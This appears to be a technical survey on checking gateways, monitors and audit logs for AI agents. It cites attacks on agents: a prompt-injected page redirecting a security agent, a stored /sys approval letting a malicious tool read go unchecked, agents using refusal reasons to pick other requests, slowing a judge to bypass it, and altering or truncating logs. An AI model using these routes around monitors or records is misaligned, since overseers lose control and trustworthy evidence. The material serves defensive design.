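Storing verdicts is a more direct way to reuse a decision. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer does this because a coding agent makes about 28,000 small requests in a typical task. A fixed list of harmless requests settles 96.69 percent of them. The language model decides only about eight, or 0.03 percent, and the system reuses its verdicts for the rest. A repeated request gets the same verdict. When the model approves a request, it can also extend the approval to a whole folder, so that everything inside is allowed without another check. On average, each of the model's verdicts settles more than 100 later requests.

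In one test, an ordinary search command requested access to a file that lists the computer's active processors. The model approved the request but extended the approval to all of `/sys`, a large folder of system settings. Later in the same run, a malicious tool read a different setting in that folder. The approval stored for the search command covered this too, so the second request was never sent to the model.

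The damage was small. The setting contained only the size of a reserved area of memory, and the model allowed the same read in other tests when asked directly. Of 340 attacks, 36 succeeded, 2 of them because of stored approvals. Joos and Pradel discard all stored verdicts at the end of each run, because a request that suits one task may be dangerous in another. If a company kept them for weeks or shared them among all its gateways, one mistake could last far longer or affect every gateway. Even within a run, if an attacker rewrites a script that the model has approved, the old approval still lets the script start, though AgentBouncer checks any new files or addresses that it tries to reach.

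A checker that keeps written notes has a similar problem, because a note such as "this customer's complaints are reliable" can affect every later verdict on that customer. Retraining spreads mistakes the most, because every copy of the checker learns them. If the retailer retrains its checker every month on refunds that nobody objected to, an unnoticed fraud becomes an example of a good refund. Staff can delete a stored approval or a note, but they can't find and delete one lesson in a trained model. They have to restore an earlier version or train again, and in either case the last audit may no longer apply.

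### A backup with no memory, or with the same mistaken one

The state a checker carries forward matters when a backup takes over. Suppose an agent has been working on a complaint for an hour. One of the emails it read contained a false claim that a manager had approved a refund to a new bank card, and the checker accepted it. The checker has also refused two other requests in the same conversation. Then the main gateway crashes, and the agent asks the backup to send $38 to the new card.

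| What the backup starts with | What it can tell about the request | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The amount and the complaint look ordinary | It may approve, unaware of the two refusals |
| The whole conversation and the first checker's notes | A manager seems to have approved the card | It probably repeats the first checker's mistake |
| The gateway's records of payments, refusals and approvals by staff | No manager has approved the card, and two requests have failed | It holds the refund for a clerk |

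These results are inferred from how such checkers work, and none of the studies above tested them. They suggest that a backup should receive facts recorded by ordinary software, but not the conclusions another model drew from the conversation. This separation is imperfect because the backup may still have to read the misleading email to understand the complaint, but it can check the claim against the records.

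An empty backup is also at a disadvantage because the agent keeps its own memory when the gateway fails. AgentBouncer reports refused requests to the agent, so an honest agent can see why a command failed and avoid the problem. An agent under an attacker's influence can use the same information to choose a different request. After a crash, the agent still has this information, but the new checker has no record of what the agent has tried. The retailer can reduce this imbalance by keeping refusals in storage that survives the crash. It could also give the agent less detailed reasons, though honest agents would then find it harder to correct their mistakes.

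### Let the model advise and a small gate decide

The main reply to all these problems is to take the final decision away from the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a rule-based gate for agents that look for security flaws in websites. Such an agent has to attack its client's site without attacking anyone else's. The company writes a contract that lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, the budgets, and where the agent may send declared findings. The gate checks every action against the contract and the agent's previous actions.

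In David and colleagues' example, the contract covers the subdomains of example.com, and a page on one of them redirects the agent to a similar-looking address at example-corp.com. The gate refuses the next request because the new address is outside the contract, whether the model was careless or had followed a hidden instruction. They prove that every sequence of actions the gate lets through satisfies the contract, whatever the model does, and they used Lean to check the core theorems. The proof assumes that every action goes through the gate, that the gate receives a correct description of it, and that the gate's code is sound.

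At the retailer, the gate would check that the order exists, that the refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid, that the money goes back to the original card, and that the refund fits within the remaining limits. The learned checker would assess the complaint. For the guarantee to hold, its assessment can only make the gate stricter. It can send a doubtful complaint to a clerk, but it can't override a rule, however high its confidence. Even if an attacker controlled the model completely, the loss would be at most $2,000 a day, all of it refunded to the cards of real customers who had placed orders.

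This arrangement also makes the copies agree again. Schneider describes a program that adjusts a machine according to a sensor. If the program reads the sensor in a loop, its output depends on how fast it runs, so it isn't a state machine. The solution is to have a separate process read the sensor and send each reading to the program as a request. Similarly, the retailer can have one component query the model once, store the opinion with the refund's number, and send it to every copy of the gate. The copies then process the same opinion, and a retry gets the stored opinion instead of querying the model again. The stored opinion should apply only to that order, amount and complaint, and it should expire soon, or it could spread as AgentBouncer's approval of `/sys` did.

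The gate can check only what the rules cover. David and colleagues exclude the meaning of the content in a permitted request, mistakes in the contract itself, and hidden signals. A refund for a kettle that was never broken can satisfy every rule, leaving the model's assessment as the only check before the money goes out. The same is true of an email to the right customer that promises something the retailer can't deliver.

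How much this matters depends on the work. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and refused everything not on its fixed list, no attack succeeded. But the agent completed only 8.24 percent of its tasks, compared with 72.94 percent with the model, mainly because the list didn't allow it to write to the files it had to repair. A less restrictive list would have allowed more work and probably more attacks. Refunds are easier to describe in advance than programming, so the retailer can put more of the decision into rules. For complaints, it still has to choose how many to leave to the model and how many to pay clerks to read.

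## Which arrangement leaves the more reliable record?

A single gateway leaves the simplest record, because one program writes every entry and sets their order. But a gateway's own log can't show that every request went through the gateway, or that the people who run it haven't rewritten the log. Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it needs a second record that somebody else keeps, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

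An auditor examining a log asks whether it contains every action, whether the entries are in the right order, and whether anyone could have changed them later.

| Arrangement | Is every action in the log? | Is the order right? | Could someone alter the log unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gateway | Every call that went through the gateway, but none that bypassed it | Yes, as the order in which the gateway handled the calls | Yes, if the gateway's administrators hold the only copy |
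| Replicas | As for a single gateway, except for entries a copy loses in a crash | Only if the copies share one numbered log | Yes, because the same administrators usually run every copy |
| Partitioned gateways | Each log covers only its own tools or models, but the logs can partly check one another | Within each log, but not between logs | Less easily, if different people run the gateways |

### Three refunds in a chain

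The usual protection against later changes to a log is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so each new fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

In this simplified example, the retailer's log starts from 100 and computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in dollars, and keeping the last three digits. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256.

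| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | 100 | 738 |
| 2 | $90 | 738 | 256 |
| 3 | $25 | 256 | 817 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund to $40. Its fingerprint should then be 206, because 7 × 738 + 40 = 5,206. An auditor who repeats the arithmetic will see that the recorded fingerprint is still 256. If the culprit changes it to 206, it no longer matches the 256 in entry 3. Changing entry 3 to match changes the last fingerprint from 817 to 467.

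With the toy rule, the culprit could also write $1,090 in entry 2, which gives 256 again. SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find such a substitute.

### What the chain does not prevent

Once the culprit corrects all the entries, the new chain is consistent, and only someone who kept the number 817 elsewhere can tell that the chain has changed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own log, since the same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it. Administrators could also cut off the end of the refund chain, because the first two refunds form a valid chain by themselves. The remedy is to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries where the administrators can't change them.

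A fingerprint kept separately from the log protects only the entries that existed when somebody saved it. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this on a log of 600 entries, with a fingerprint saved after the first 400. The fingerprint revealed the deletion when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550.

The chain also can't show that the gateway failed to log an action. If the gateway pays a refund without logging it, the next entry links to the last entry before the refund, and every fingerprint is correct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

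Zhao also cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026) in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. *Hearsay* also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software that runs the agent writes the record.

Two simple measures reduce accidental losses. Zhou's monitor saves each decision to permanent storage before it allows the call, and blocks the call if it can't save. A crash may then leave an entry for a refund that never went out, but that is easier to investigate than a refund with no entry. The other measure is to number the entries, so that if the log goes from 56 to 58, a reader can tell that entry 57 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a separate series of numbers for each channel the agent uses, which would also suit replicas. But numbering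 doesn't cover actions outside those channels, and a dishonest administrator can renumber the log if there is only one copy.

### Putting entries in order

Agents often make several calls at once, so even a single gateway needs a rule for ordering them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system in which one writer numbers every event and can mark those that ran at the same time, so that readers don't assume one caused the next. Several processes can also share a log if they take turns writing to it. In Zhou's test, 20 simultaneous checks produced one valid chain with all 20 entries.

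Partitioned gateways make it harder to establish the order of events across logs. Suppose the data gateway logs a read of customer 4417's file at 10:02:14.1, and the mail gateway logs an outside email at 10:02:14.3. If their clocks may differ by half a second, the email may have gone out first and so couldn't contain the file. The mail gateway can show that the read came first by copying the read's fingerprint into its own entry, because that fingerprint didn't exist before the read. Bindschaedler and colleagues use this kind of link when one agent delegates work to another.

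### Receipts and second records

A signed receipt is a digitally signed statement about one action, so others can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. Errico's specification requires the receipt to bind together the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. How much the receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software signs the receipts. They expose false model output, such as a count of five results for a search that returned three, but they don't protect against a company that tampers with the software. For the same reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

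In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt. At the retailer, the payment company would sign fingerprints of the refund request and its answer, along with the time and the result. It would then encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the people running it could forge a receipt unless the service helped them. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts.

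A receipt can be misleading even if its signature is valid. Zhou created signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to, and the verification program accepted five kinds of contradiction until Zhou added the missing comparisons. Another fault occurred before signing, when one adapter joined the parts of a command with spaces. As a result, an order to delete one file called "old invoices" could leave the same record as an order to delete two files, "old" and "invoices".

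The retailer can get much of the benefit without receipts by comparing its gateway's log with the payment company's every night. If a refund appears only in the payment company's log, it bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost the entry. A refund that appears only in the gateway's log either failed or never existed, and somebody made up the entry. The retailer can also check the model provider's usage records. Requests that appear there but not in the model gateway's log suggest that someone has copied the key.

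Partitioned gateways allow another comparison, because any refund that Model A proposes should appear in both gateways' logs. A refund call with no matching proposal came from the agent's own code or from a model reached by another route. But if one administrator can edit both logs, comparing them will reveal only accidental discrepancies. In LiteLLM's October breach, the attacker used yet another account to delete the build jobs' records, so what an administrator can do to the logs matters as much as how many logs there are.

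Zhao shows that a claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to support. Suppose the retailer claims that a clerk approved every refund. One refund without an approval disproves this if the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim requires a record of every refund, including any that bypassed the gateway, and a matching approval for each. If the approval log for the relevant hour is lost, the auditor can't decide either way. The approval should also name the order and the amount, and a system outside the agent's control should record it, because a confirmation logged by the agent's chat window proves only that the window logged a click.

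### Lessons from website certificates

Web browsers had a similar problem with certificates, the signed files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google's sites. Google couldn't have found them in its own records, because it had never requested them.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published as a standard in 2013, puts certificates in public append-only logs run by several organisations. Site owners search these logs for certificates they didn't request. Chrome has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. The retailer would get similar protection if the payment company refused any refund request that lacked proof of a log entry.

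A log's operator could still show one history to site owners and another to browsers. To make this detectable, the log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results the same way until a single fingerprint, the root, covers every entry. About 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. The operator can also prove that entries have only been added since an earlier root.

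Independent witnesses can then check the operator. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new root only if that root extends the old one. Figuera traces this idea to work by Ewa Syta and colleagues in 2016 and applies it to agents' receipts. Suppose an auditor accepts a root only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

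Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks, where two histories share a beginning and then diverge. The hash chain exposed none of them because each history was consistent by itself, but comparison with roots published on a public blockchain exposed all ten. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain. They think a log or timestamping service could be cheaper and simpler if both sides can agree on one in advance. The retailer and the payment company already have a contract, so they could name one there.

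### Can software notice that a record is missing?

For some actions, nobody else keeps a record, so a company can only look for gaps in the usual pattern. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested this on five AI agents that handled orders for an online shop. An order agent normally starts, validates the order, routes it and confirms it. A statistical model learned such sequences from 8,000 normal runs over 12 hours. It then estimated the probability of each new sequence and raised an alert if the probability was below a threshold. About 5 percent of the training sequences also fell below that threshold.

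The method detected 92.3 percent of omissions. An earlier version that only counted records detected 71 percent, because many agents legitimately produce records in bursts. Most of the missed omissions involved retries and fallbacks that were not in the training data. When the system also blocked high-risk operations it couldn't verify, availability fell by 11.5 percent during the omission attacks.

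If normal traffic resembled the training data, the threshold would also produce about 33 false alerts an hour at the training rate of 667 runs an hour. If an agent's software left out every record of a task, the method would have no sequence to flag. The system was small, and Pathak and Jain did not test attackers who adapt to it. I would use this method to find faulty logging and rely on the payment company's log for refunds.

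### Reconstructing a long task

Even a complete list of tool calls may not explain a refund. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads an email falsely claiming that the retailer owes the customer a goodwill payment, and saves the claim as a note. On Thursday, another session loads the note and requests the refund. The tool gateway's log contains only Thursday's refund. An investigator also needs records linking the refund to the note and the note to the email.

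Shah and Kathrotia would therefore record every step that moves information: reading, assembling the prompt, condensing the conversation, saving notes, merging them, acting, undoing and delegating. Each record states who acted and under which approval, identifies what went in and came out, and lists the checks made. After an undo, the investigator also needs to know whether the model's server kept any of the discarded conversation, because anything it kept can still influence the agent.

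They compared three kinds of record on 120 normal runs and 120 with planted faults.

| Records available | Faults detected | Normal runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary traces of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every transfer of information | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between inputs and outputs, the full records identified the faulty step in only 48.3 percent of cases. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, and many of the faults depend on information that tool logs never contain, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday incidents. Still, a tool gateway alone would probably leave the investigator with something like the first row. A model gateway can add Thursday's prompt, including the note, but the agent's software has to record where the note came from, and the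 investigator may suspect that software.

The format of the records matters too. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one policy check, only one of the 79 matches was correct. Searching a dedicated field returned only that one.

### What to record about a learned checker

To review a rule's verdict, an auditor needs the rule's version, its inputs and any stored state it used. A verdict from a learned checker requires more:

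- the model that the gateway requested and the version that the provider reported, which can differ;
- the checker's instructions and settings;
- everything the model received, including the customer's email, other refunds in the same prompt, and any notes or stored verdicts;
- the facts the gateway looked up, such as the order total at that moment;
- the model's full answer, the verdict the gateway took from it, and any later decision by a clerk;
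- the versions of the tool's schema and of the rules that used the verdict.

With these, a reviewer can judge whether the verdict was reasonable given what the model received, even if a rerun would give a different verdict. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their log because it varies between versions and because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

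### Logs full of secrets

Such detailed logs are valuable to thieves. A request to a model usually includes the whole conversation so far, so an email the agent reads in the first of 20 steps may appear in 19 later prompts. The retailer can store the text once and put only its fingerprint and location in each entry. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, a thousand such entries take about half a megabyte, excluding the stored text.

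If all gateways share one store, anyone who breaks in gets everything, but the retailer has only one place to guard and one place to delete from when a customer asks. Separate stores limit what one breach exposes. However, the same address may be in both the tool log and the model log, and investigators often have to copy both logs into a third place to compare them.

It is probably better to separate the logs by content than by gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep fingerprints and basic facts in the chain and encrypt the full text elsewhere, with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. But the keys for each batch of events come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't permanently erase its text either, because the batch key can be used to recreate the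 deleted key.

Fingerprints can also leak short values. Anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 four-digit order numbers and look for a match, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend fingerprints that require a secret key. They also recommend keeping the source of a saved note for as long as the note exists. If the retailer has to delete Monday's email after 90 days, it should delete the agent's note at the same time.

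The log should not contain credentials. The gateway should log which key it used, but not the key itself, and mask passwords before writing an entry. If a password gets into the log anyway, the retailer should change the password, because it can't be sure of erasing every copy.

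## How much delay does checking add, and which designs reduce it?

A rule-based check usually adds a few milliseconds to a request, a language-model judge can add seconds, and a person can add minutes. The delay a customer notices therefore depends mostly on how often the gateway consults a model or a person.

Checking a request takes up to five steps, each of which adds delay: sending the request to the checker and getting an answer back, evaluating rules, looking up shared state, having a model judge the request, and waiting for a person to approve it. A simple request needs only the first two, while a doubtful refund at the retailer might need all five.

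### Rules and distance

Aegis is an open-source program that holds each tool call while a separate gateway searches the call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and applies the company's rules. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) timed 1,000 consecutive calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the paper gives 8.1 and 20.8 milliseconds, a difference too small to matter here. These times include the trip to the gateway, which was short because the deployment was local.

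In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) measured a model-access gateway that PayPal built on Envoy, a widely used program for forwarding network traffic. The gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and one request in a hundred was delayed by more than 10 or 11 milliseconds. The delay was the same at about 1,100 and 2,260 requests a second, and doubling the number of machines hardly changed it. This suggests that the delay came from a fixed amount of work per request rather than from waiting in a queue.

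The test conditions were favourable. A simulated provider answered every request after 110 milliseconds, and the program that generated the requests ran in the same cluster as the gateway. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could check it from memory. The measurement covered identifying the caller, finding the model, obtaining the provider's credential and rewriting the request. It did not include processing the answer, and it does not indicate how long a learned checker would take.

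Kairos, the monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, adds similar delays. Hempel and colleagues measured about 1.9 milliseconds for each operation on a small file and 1.15 milliseconds for each of 50 permitted web requests, without a model judging any of them.

Distance can easily add more delay than any of these. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the retailer's agent and its tools are in Europe and the only gateway is 6,000 kilometres away, each crossing takes at least 30 milliseconds. A call travels from the agent to the gateway and back across the ocean to the tool, and the result returns the same way. These four crossings add at least 120 milliseconds per call. If the gateway only sends a verdict to an enforcement point near the agent, each call needs just two crossings.

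Shared state also adds delay, depending on how far away it is stored. A spending counter in the same building can respond almost immediately, while one across the ocean takes at least 60 milliseconds. Suppose the retailer keeps three copies of the counter and needs two to agree. If they respond after 2, 15 and 60 milliseconds, the gateway can proceed after 15, when the second response arrives. Keeping two copies close together therefore reduces the delay, but it also makes a fire or power cut more likely to stop both.

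### Models and people

The time a learned checker adds depends on how many requests reach its model. Joos and Pradel report that AgentBouncer, the monitor for coding agents, adds an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model fees to a task without an attack. Its model makes about eight decisions in a typical task. Each would take about six seconds if they accounted for all the extra time, but the true average is probably lower because the 47 seconds also include intercepting thousands of requests that never reach the model. AgentSentinel, the most similar earlier defence in their comparison, added about three and a half minutes per task, 4.5 times as long.

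A judge that repeats the agent's own work is slower still. AttriGuard reruns the agent's model on a history rewritten so that outside text no longer works as instructions, and blocks any tool call the model doesn't propose again. Hempel and colleagues cite a reported threefold increase in latency with AttriGuard.

When Aegis holds a call for human approval, the agent stops completely. Its software checks for an answer every two seconds and gives up after five minutes. A full five-minute wait delays a task as much as about 36,000 rule checks, though five minutes is a configured limit and doesn't show how quickly people respond.

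| Checker | Measured delay | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Yuan and colleagues) | 8.3 ms per tool call (median) | 1,000 calls, local deployment, rules only |
| PayPal's model gateway (Sasidharan and colleagues) | 4 ms per model request (median) | Up to 2,262 requests a second, simulated provider, core checks only |
| Kairos (Hempel and colleagues) | About 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.15 ms per web request (averages) | Small files and 50 permitted requests, no model |
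| AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel) | 47 s per task (average) | Coding tasks without attacks, model consulted when needed |

### Forty tool calls

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 40 tool calls, one after another, to settle a complicated complaint, and the work takes two minutes without any checks.

| Checks | Time added | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-millisecond rule check on every call | 0.32 seconds | 0.3% |
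| The same rule checks, and a one-second judge on five risky calls | 5.32 seconds | 4.4% |
| A one-second judge on every call | 40 seconds | 33% |

Judging only the five risky calls avoids most of the checking delay. But if a rule picks those five, a harmful call among the other 35 never reaches the judge. The retailer can reduce this risk by selecting calls based on what the tool can do. For example, it could send every refund and every outside email to the judge, regardless of the text.

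False alarms can add more delay than the checks themselves. Aegis raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls. Ordinary database queries triggered all 6 because their conditions contained "or", which resembles a known attack. At that rate, a retailer whose tasks each make 40 calls would see about one false alarm in every two tasks. If a clerk took three minutes to review each alarm, the average task would take 86 seconds longer. The retailer would save far more time by correcting that one pattern for its database tool than by buying a faster gateway.

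### Three judges in sequence or in parallel

When several judges must all approve a call, consulting them in sequence takes the sum of their times, while consulting them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest judge. For example, three judges that need 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds take 3.3 seconds in sequence and 1.5 seconds in parallel.

Consulting the three judges in sequence can save money, because if the first objects, the gateway doesn't have to pay for the other two. But most refunds are legitimate, so it usually has to consult all three.

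Adding judges makes slow calls more common. Suppose each of three judges takes longer than two seconds in 1 percent of calls, and these delays are independent. The probability that all three answer within two seconds is 0.99³, or 0.9703, so about 3 percent of calls take longer. Over 40 calls, the chance of waiting more than two seconds at least once is 33 percent with one judge and 70 percent with three.

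If two approvals out of three are enough, the gateway can act as soon as two judges agree, so one slow judge makes no difference unless the other two disagree. If the judges' delays are independent, two or more are slow at once in only 0.03 percent of calls. However, three judges on the same overloaded server will tend to be slow together. If they always are, both rules give a wait of more than two seconds in 1 percent of calls.

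A time limit caps the wait, but the retailer has to decide how to treat a missing answer. If it counts as a refusal, the 3 percent of slow calls become false alarms. If the gateway goes ahead without the missing judge, an attacker can bypass that judge by slowing it down, perhaps with a very long email.

### Moving the checker closer

Running replicas of the gateway near the agents can shorten the trip. In the transatlantic example, four ocean crossings per call add 4.8 seconds over 40 calls, and a replica in Europe removes nearly all of that delay. The replica saves much less time if the tool is across the ocean, because the request has to cross it anyway.

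The replicas still need the same rules, and a replica that misses an update can apply outdated permissions. A payment that counts toward a shared limit may also have to wait for a distant counter. If every replica can use every credential, a thief could steal the retailer's credentials from more places.

Running a local checker beside each agent reduces delay further. Fleming and colleagues compare this arrangement with a central hub. The local checker needs no extra network trip, and if one crashes, only its own agent stops. The hub always has one current set of rules and can share expensive processors among all the agents, but every message has to make an extra trip through it, and all the agents stop if it fails.

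Running a checking model beside every agent can also waste a lot of hardware. If a small model needs 4 gigabytes of memory, 1,000 copies need 4 terabytes, even when most of the agents are idle.

New rules take time to reach the local checkers. Fleming and colleagues estimate this time as T ≈ ln(N)/β, where N is the number of checkers and β is the rate at which each passes updates on. They expect 1,000 checkers to have the same rules within milliseconds. Since ln(1,000) is about 6.9, reaching them all in 7 milliseconds would require a β of about 1,000 per second. Checkers on different continents can't pass updates on that fast, because a message takes at least 30 milliseconds to cross an ocean. A delay of a tenth of a second would still be short enough for most purposes. A checker that loses its connection and keeps applying the old rules for hours is a greater danger.

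Fleming and colleagues prefer to combine local checkers with a central cluster. The local checkers mask personal data by pattern, store results and handle simple routing, while the cluster handles messages above a certain "complexity score". The design targets, which are not measurements, are under 10 milliseconds for a memory search and under 50 for a small specialised model. Complexity also seems the wrong measure for a security check, since a very simple message such as "refund order 4417" can still request a harmful action.

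The retailer could divide the work by the information each decision needs. A checker beside the agent can mask card numbers and block tools outside the agent's role. A central service would keep the $2,000 daily counter and the single-use approvals. If the connection to that service fails, refunds have to wait. The local checker has to run where the agent can't change it.

### Reusing verdicts

Without its fixed list and stored verdicts, AgentBouncer would judge about 28,000 requests in a typical task, which would take almost eight hours at one second each. Storing verdicts helps because a coding agent repeatedly reads the same files and starts the same programs. It would help less with refunds, since nearly every refund involves a different order and complaint.

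A wrong stored approval can also let later harmful requests through, as happened with the `/sys` folder, and a correct one can become wrong when the facts change. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses changing facts by storing a rule's result under the version numbers of both the rule and the object it concerns. At the retailer, a partial refund would give the order record a new version, so an earlier approval for the full amount would no longer apply.

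This method detects changes only in facts that have version numbers. If a verdict also depends on how much the agent has spent today, the stored entry has to include the spending total. Since the total changes with every payment, almost no stored verdict could be reused. The retailer would do better to store check results that change slowly, such as whether an order exists, and look up the total each time.

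### Holding the effect while the agent continues

A gateway can also let the agent continue while an action waits for a decision. Kairos does this with doubtful file changes and can do it with some web requests. If a web request would only return a confirmation, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in answer. The agent waits only when it needs the actual answer.

Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to approve a refund, and the agent has two minutes of other work. If the gateway notifies the clerk at once and holds the refund while the agent does that work, the agent waits only one minute. Kairos's prototype instead consults its judge only when a held action has to be settled, for example at the end of the task or when a second doubtful action needs holding. This gives the judge more evidence, but the review doesn't overlap with the agent's other work.

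Kairos's rules handled 83 percent of actions in ordinary AgentDojo tasks without the judge. The judge increased token use by 17.7 percent in those tasks and by 33.6 percent under attack.

By the time a reviewer refuses a held action, the agent may have done other work that depends on it. Suppose the agent requests the kettle refund, receives a stand-in confirmation and emails the customer that her money is on its way. The gateway has to hold that email as well and discard it if the clerk refuses the refund. It can't remove the stand-in confirmation from the model's context, so it notifies the agent that the refund never went out, but the agent may still act as if it had.

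Hempel and colleagues found that the agent completed fewer tasks with Kairos on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to plan as it goes. Under attack, it completed 37.1 percent of its tasks, compared with a published 55.5 percent for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. Without attacks, the drop was small, from 53.3 percent to 51.7 percent. Holding therefore suits actions near the end of a task, because few later steps depend on them.

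### PayPal's model gateway

PayPal's gateway combines a central set of rules with a short path for each request. PayPal's engineers report that in September 2026 it gave more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications access to more than 100 models. They say it handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day, and more than 2,000 customer phone calls at once with a speaking model. They also report that it was available 99.999 percent of the time, which would allow about five minutes of outage a year.

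Sasidharan and colleagues divided the work by the kind of delay it causes. A separate control service checks identity, permissions and budgets, which requires information from other systems. A small program inside Envoy translates between providers' formats and counts tokens, using only the text itself. A model sends a long answer in thousands of pieces, and with this division they normally reach the user without passing through the control service.

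The exception is data protection. For some applications, pattern rules and a learned detector check requests for personal and payment data before they leave the company. The gateway can, for example, replace a customer's name with an invented one and put the real name back in the answer, which means it has to process the answer as well.

A new rule reaches the gateway in several steps. Suppose a department wants to cap each person's monthly spending on an expensive model:

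1. The department's administrator enters the cap. A central administrator may have to approve it, and nobody can approve their own request.
2. One server assembles all the rules, the access data for models and a copy of the organisation chart into a numbered bundle.
3. Every copy of the gateway regularly checks for a new bundle and loads it without restarting.
4. The administrators can compare the saved version with the version in force, so they know when the cap has taken effect.

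New caps normally start in shadow mode, in which the gateway records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Without this step, a new cap could immediately stop some people's work, because it also counts money spent earlier in the month.

The gateway compares the cap with the spending already on record, but it records the cost of a request only when the answer ends. Someone close to the cap could therefore probably exceed it by starting ten long requests at once. Reserving an estimated cost at the start of each request would close this gap, but it would require an extra update to the counter every time.

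The gateway rejects requests if the control service is down, and it doesn't send text if the data-protection check can't finish. If a new bundle won't load, each copy of the gateway keeps the last one that worked. A copy that starts with an invalid configuration doesn't serve any requests. Requests still go through if the service that collects measurements is down. Usage records originally went through a queue in the control service's memory, which lost entries when it filled up or the service shut down. Envoy now writes them to its own log without a lookup in another system.

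Phone calls needed different treatment because a call can last half an hour and the customer can't simply retry it. Before an update, the old copy of the gateway stops accepting new calls and waits up to an hour for the current ones to end. PayPal updated the gateway more than ten times during live calls without dropping one. A crash would still cut off the calls on the affected copy, because they would have no time to finish.

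Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that centralising access concentrates risk, because the gateway can obtain credentials for every provider and is therefore a valuable target for credential theft. They conclude that the gateway must be as well protected as the most sensitive application it serves. Users hold only internal credentials, so a leaked application file doesn't reveal a provider's key, but this doesn't help if an attacker controls the gateway.

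The program is also large for something so sensitive. Its services contain about 52,000 lines of code, not counting tests, so an auditor can't examine it as thoroughly as Khan examined the small gate in SoundGate. A separate PayPal platform currently controls agents' tools, but the engineers are working on routing tool calls through the model gateway's entry point too, which would put even more behind it.

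### Central rules and local checks in engineering

Wang and colleagues also use central services to manage rules and their versions, in a design for agents that change product designs, run simulations and update a company's official engineering records. But small checkers next to each design or simulation program enforce the rules and examine the results.

These checks are local because they need details that a central gateway wouldn't receive. In one example, an agent has to widen the channels in a battery's cooling plate from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program reports that it saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. A gateway that receives only the request and the success message would accept the result, but a checker beside the program can open the file and measure the channels.

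The central service decides only whether a new design becomes the official version. If another agent has changed the official version since the checks, the service refuses the update, and the submitting agent has to repeat the comparison with the newer design.

When the central part is unavailable, PayPal's gateway rejects every request that needs the control service. The engineering design stops risky changes but lets low-risk reading continue with a log entry. Nobody may use the results of that reading as formal evidence. A site without a connection can work from a copy of the rules that expires after a set time, but anything that depends on the current official version has to wait.

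Wang and colleagues' system also lets a slow job finish after the agent's permission expires, but keeps the results separate until it has checked them against the current rules and the current design. If a simulation takes six hours and permission expires after four, stopping it would waste the first four hours. Letting it finish wastes computing time if the design has changed in the meantime, but an outdated result can't reach the official records unnoticed.

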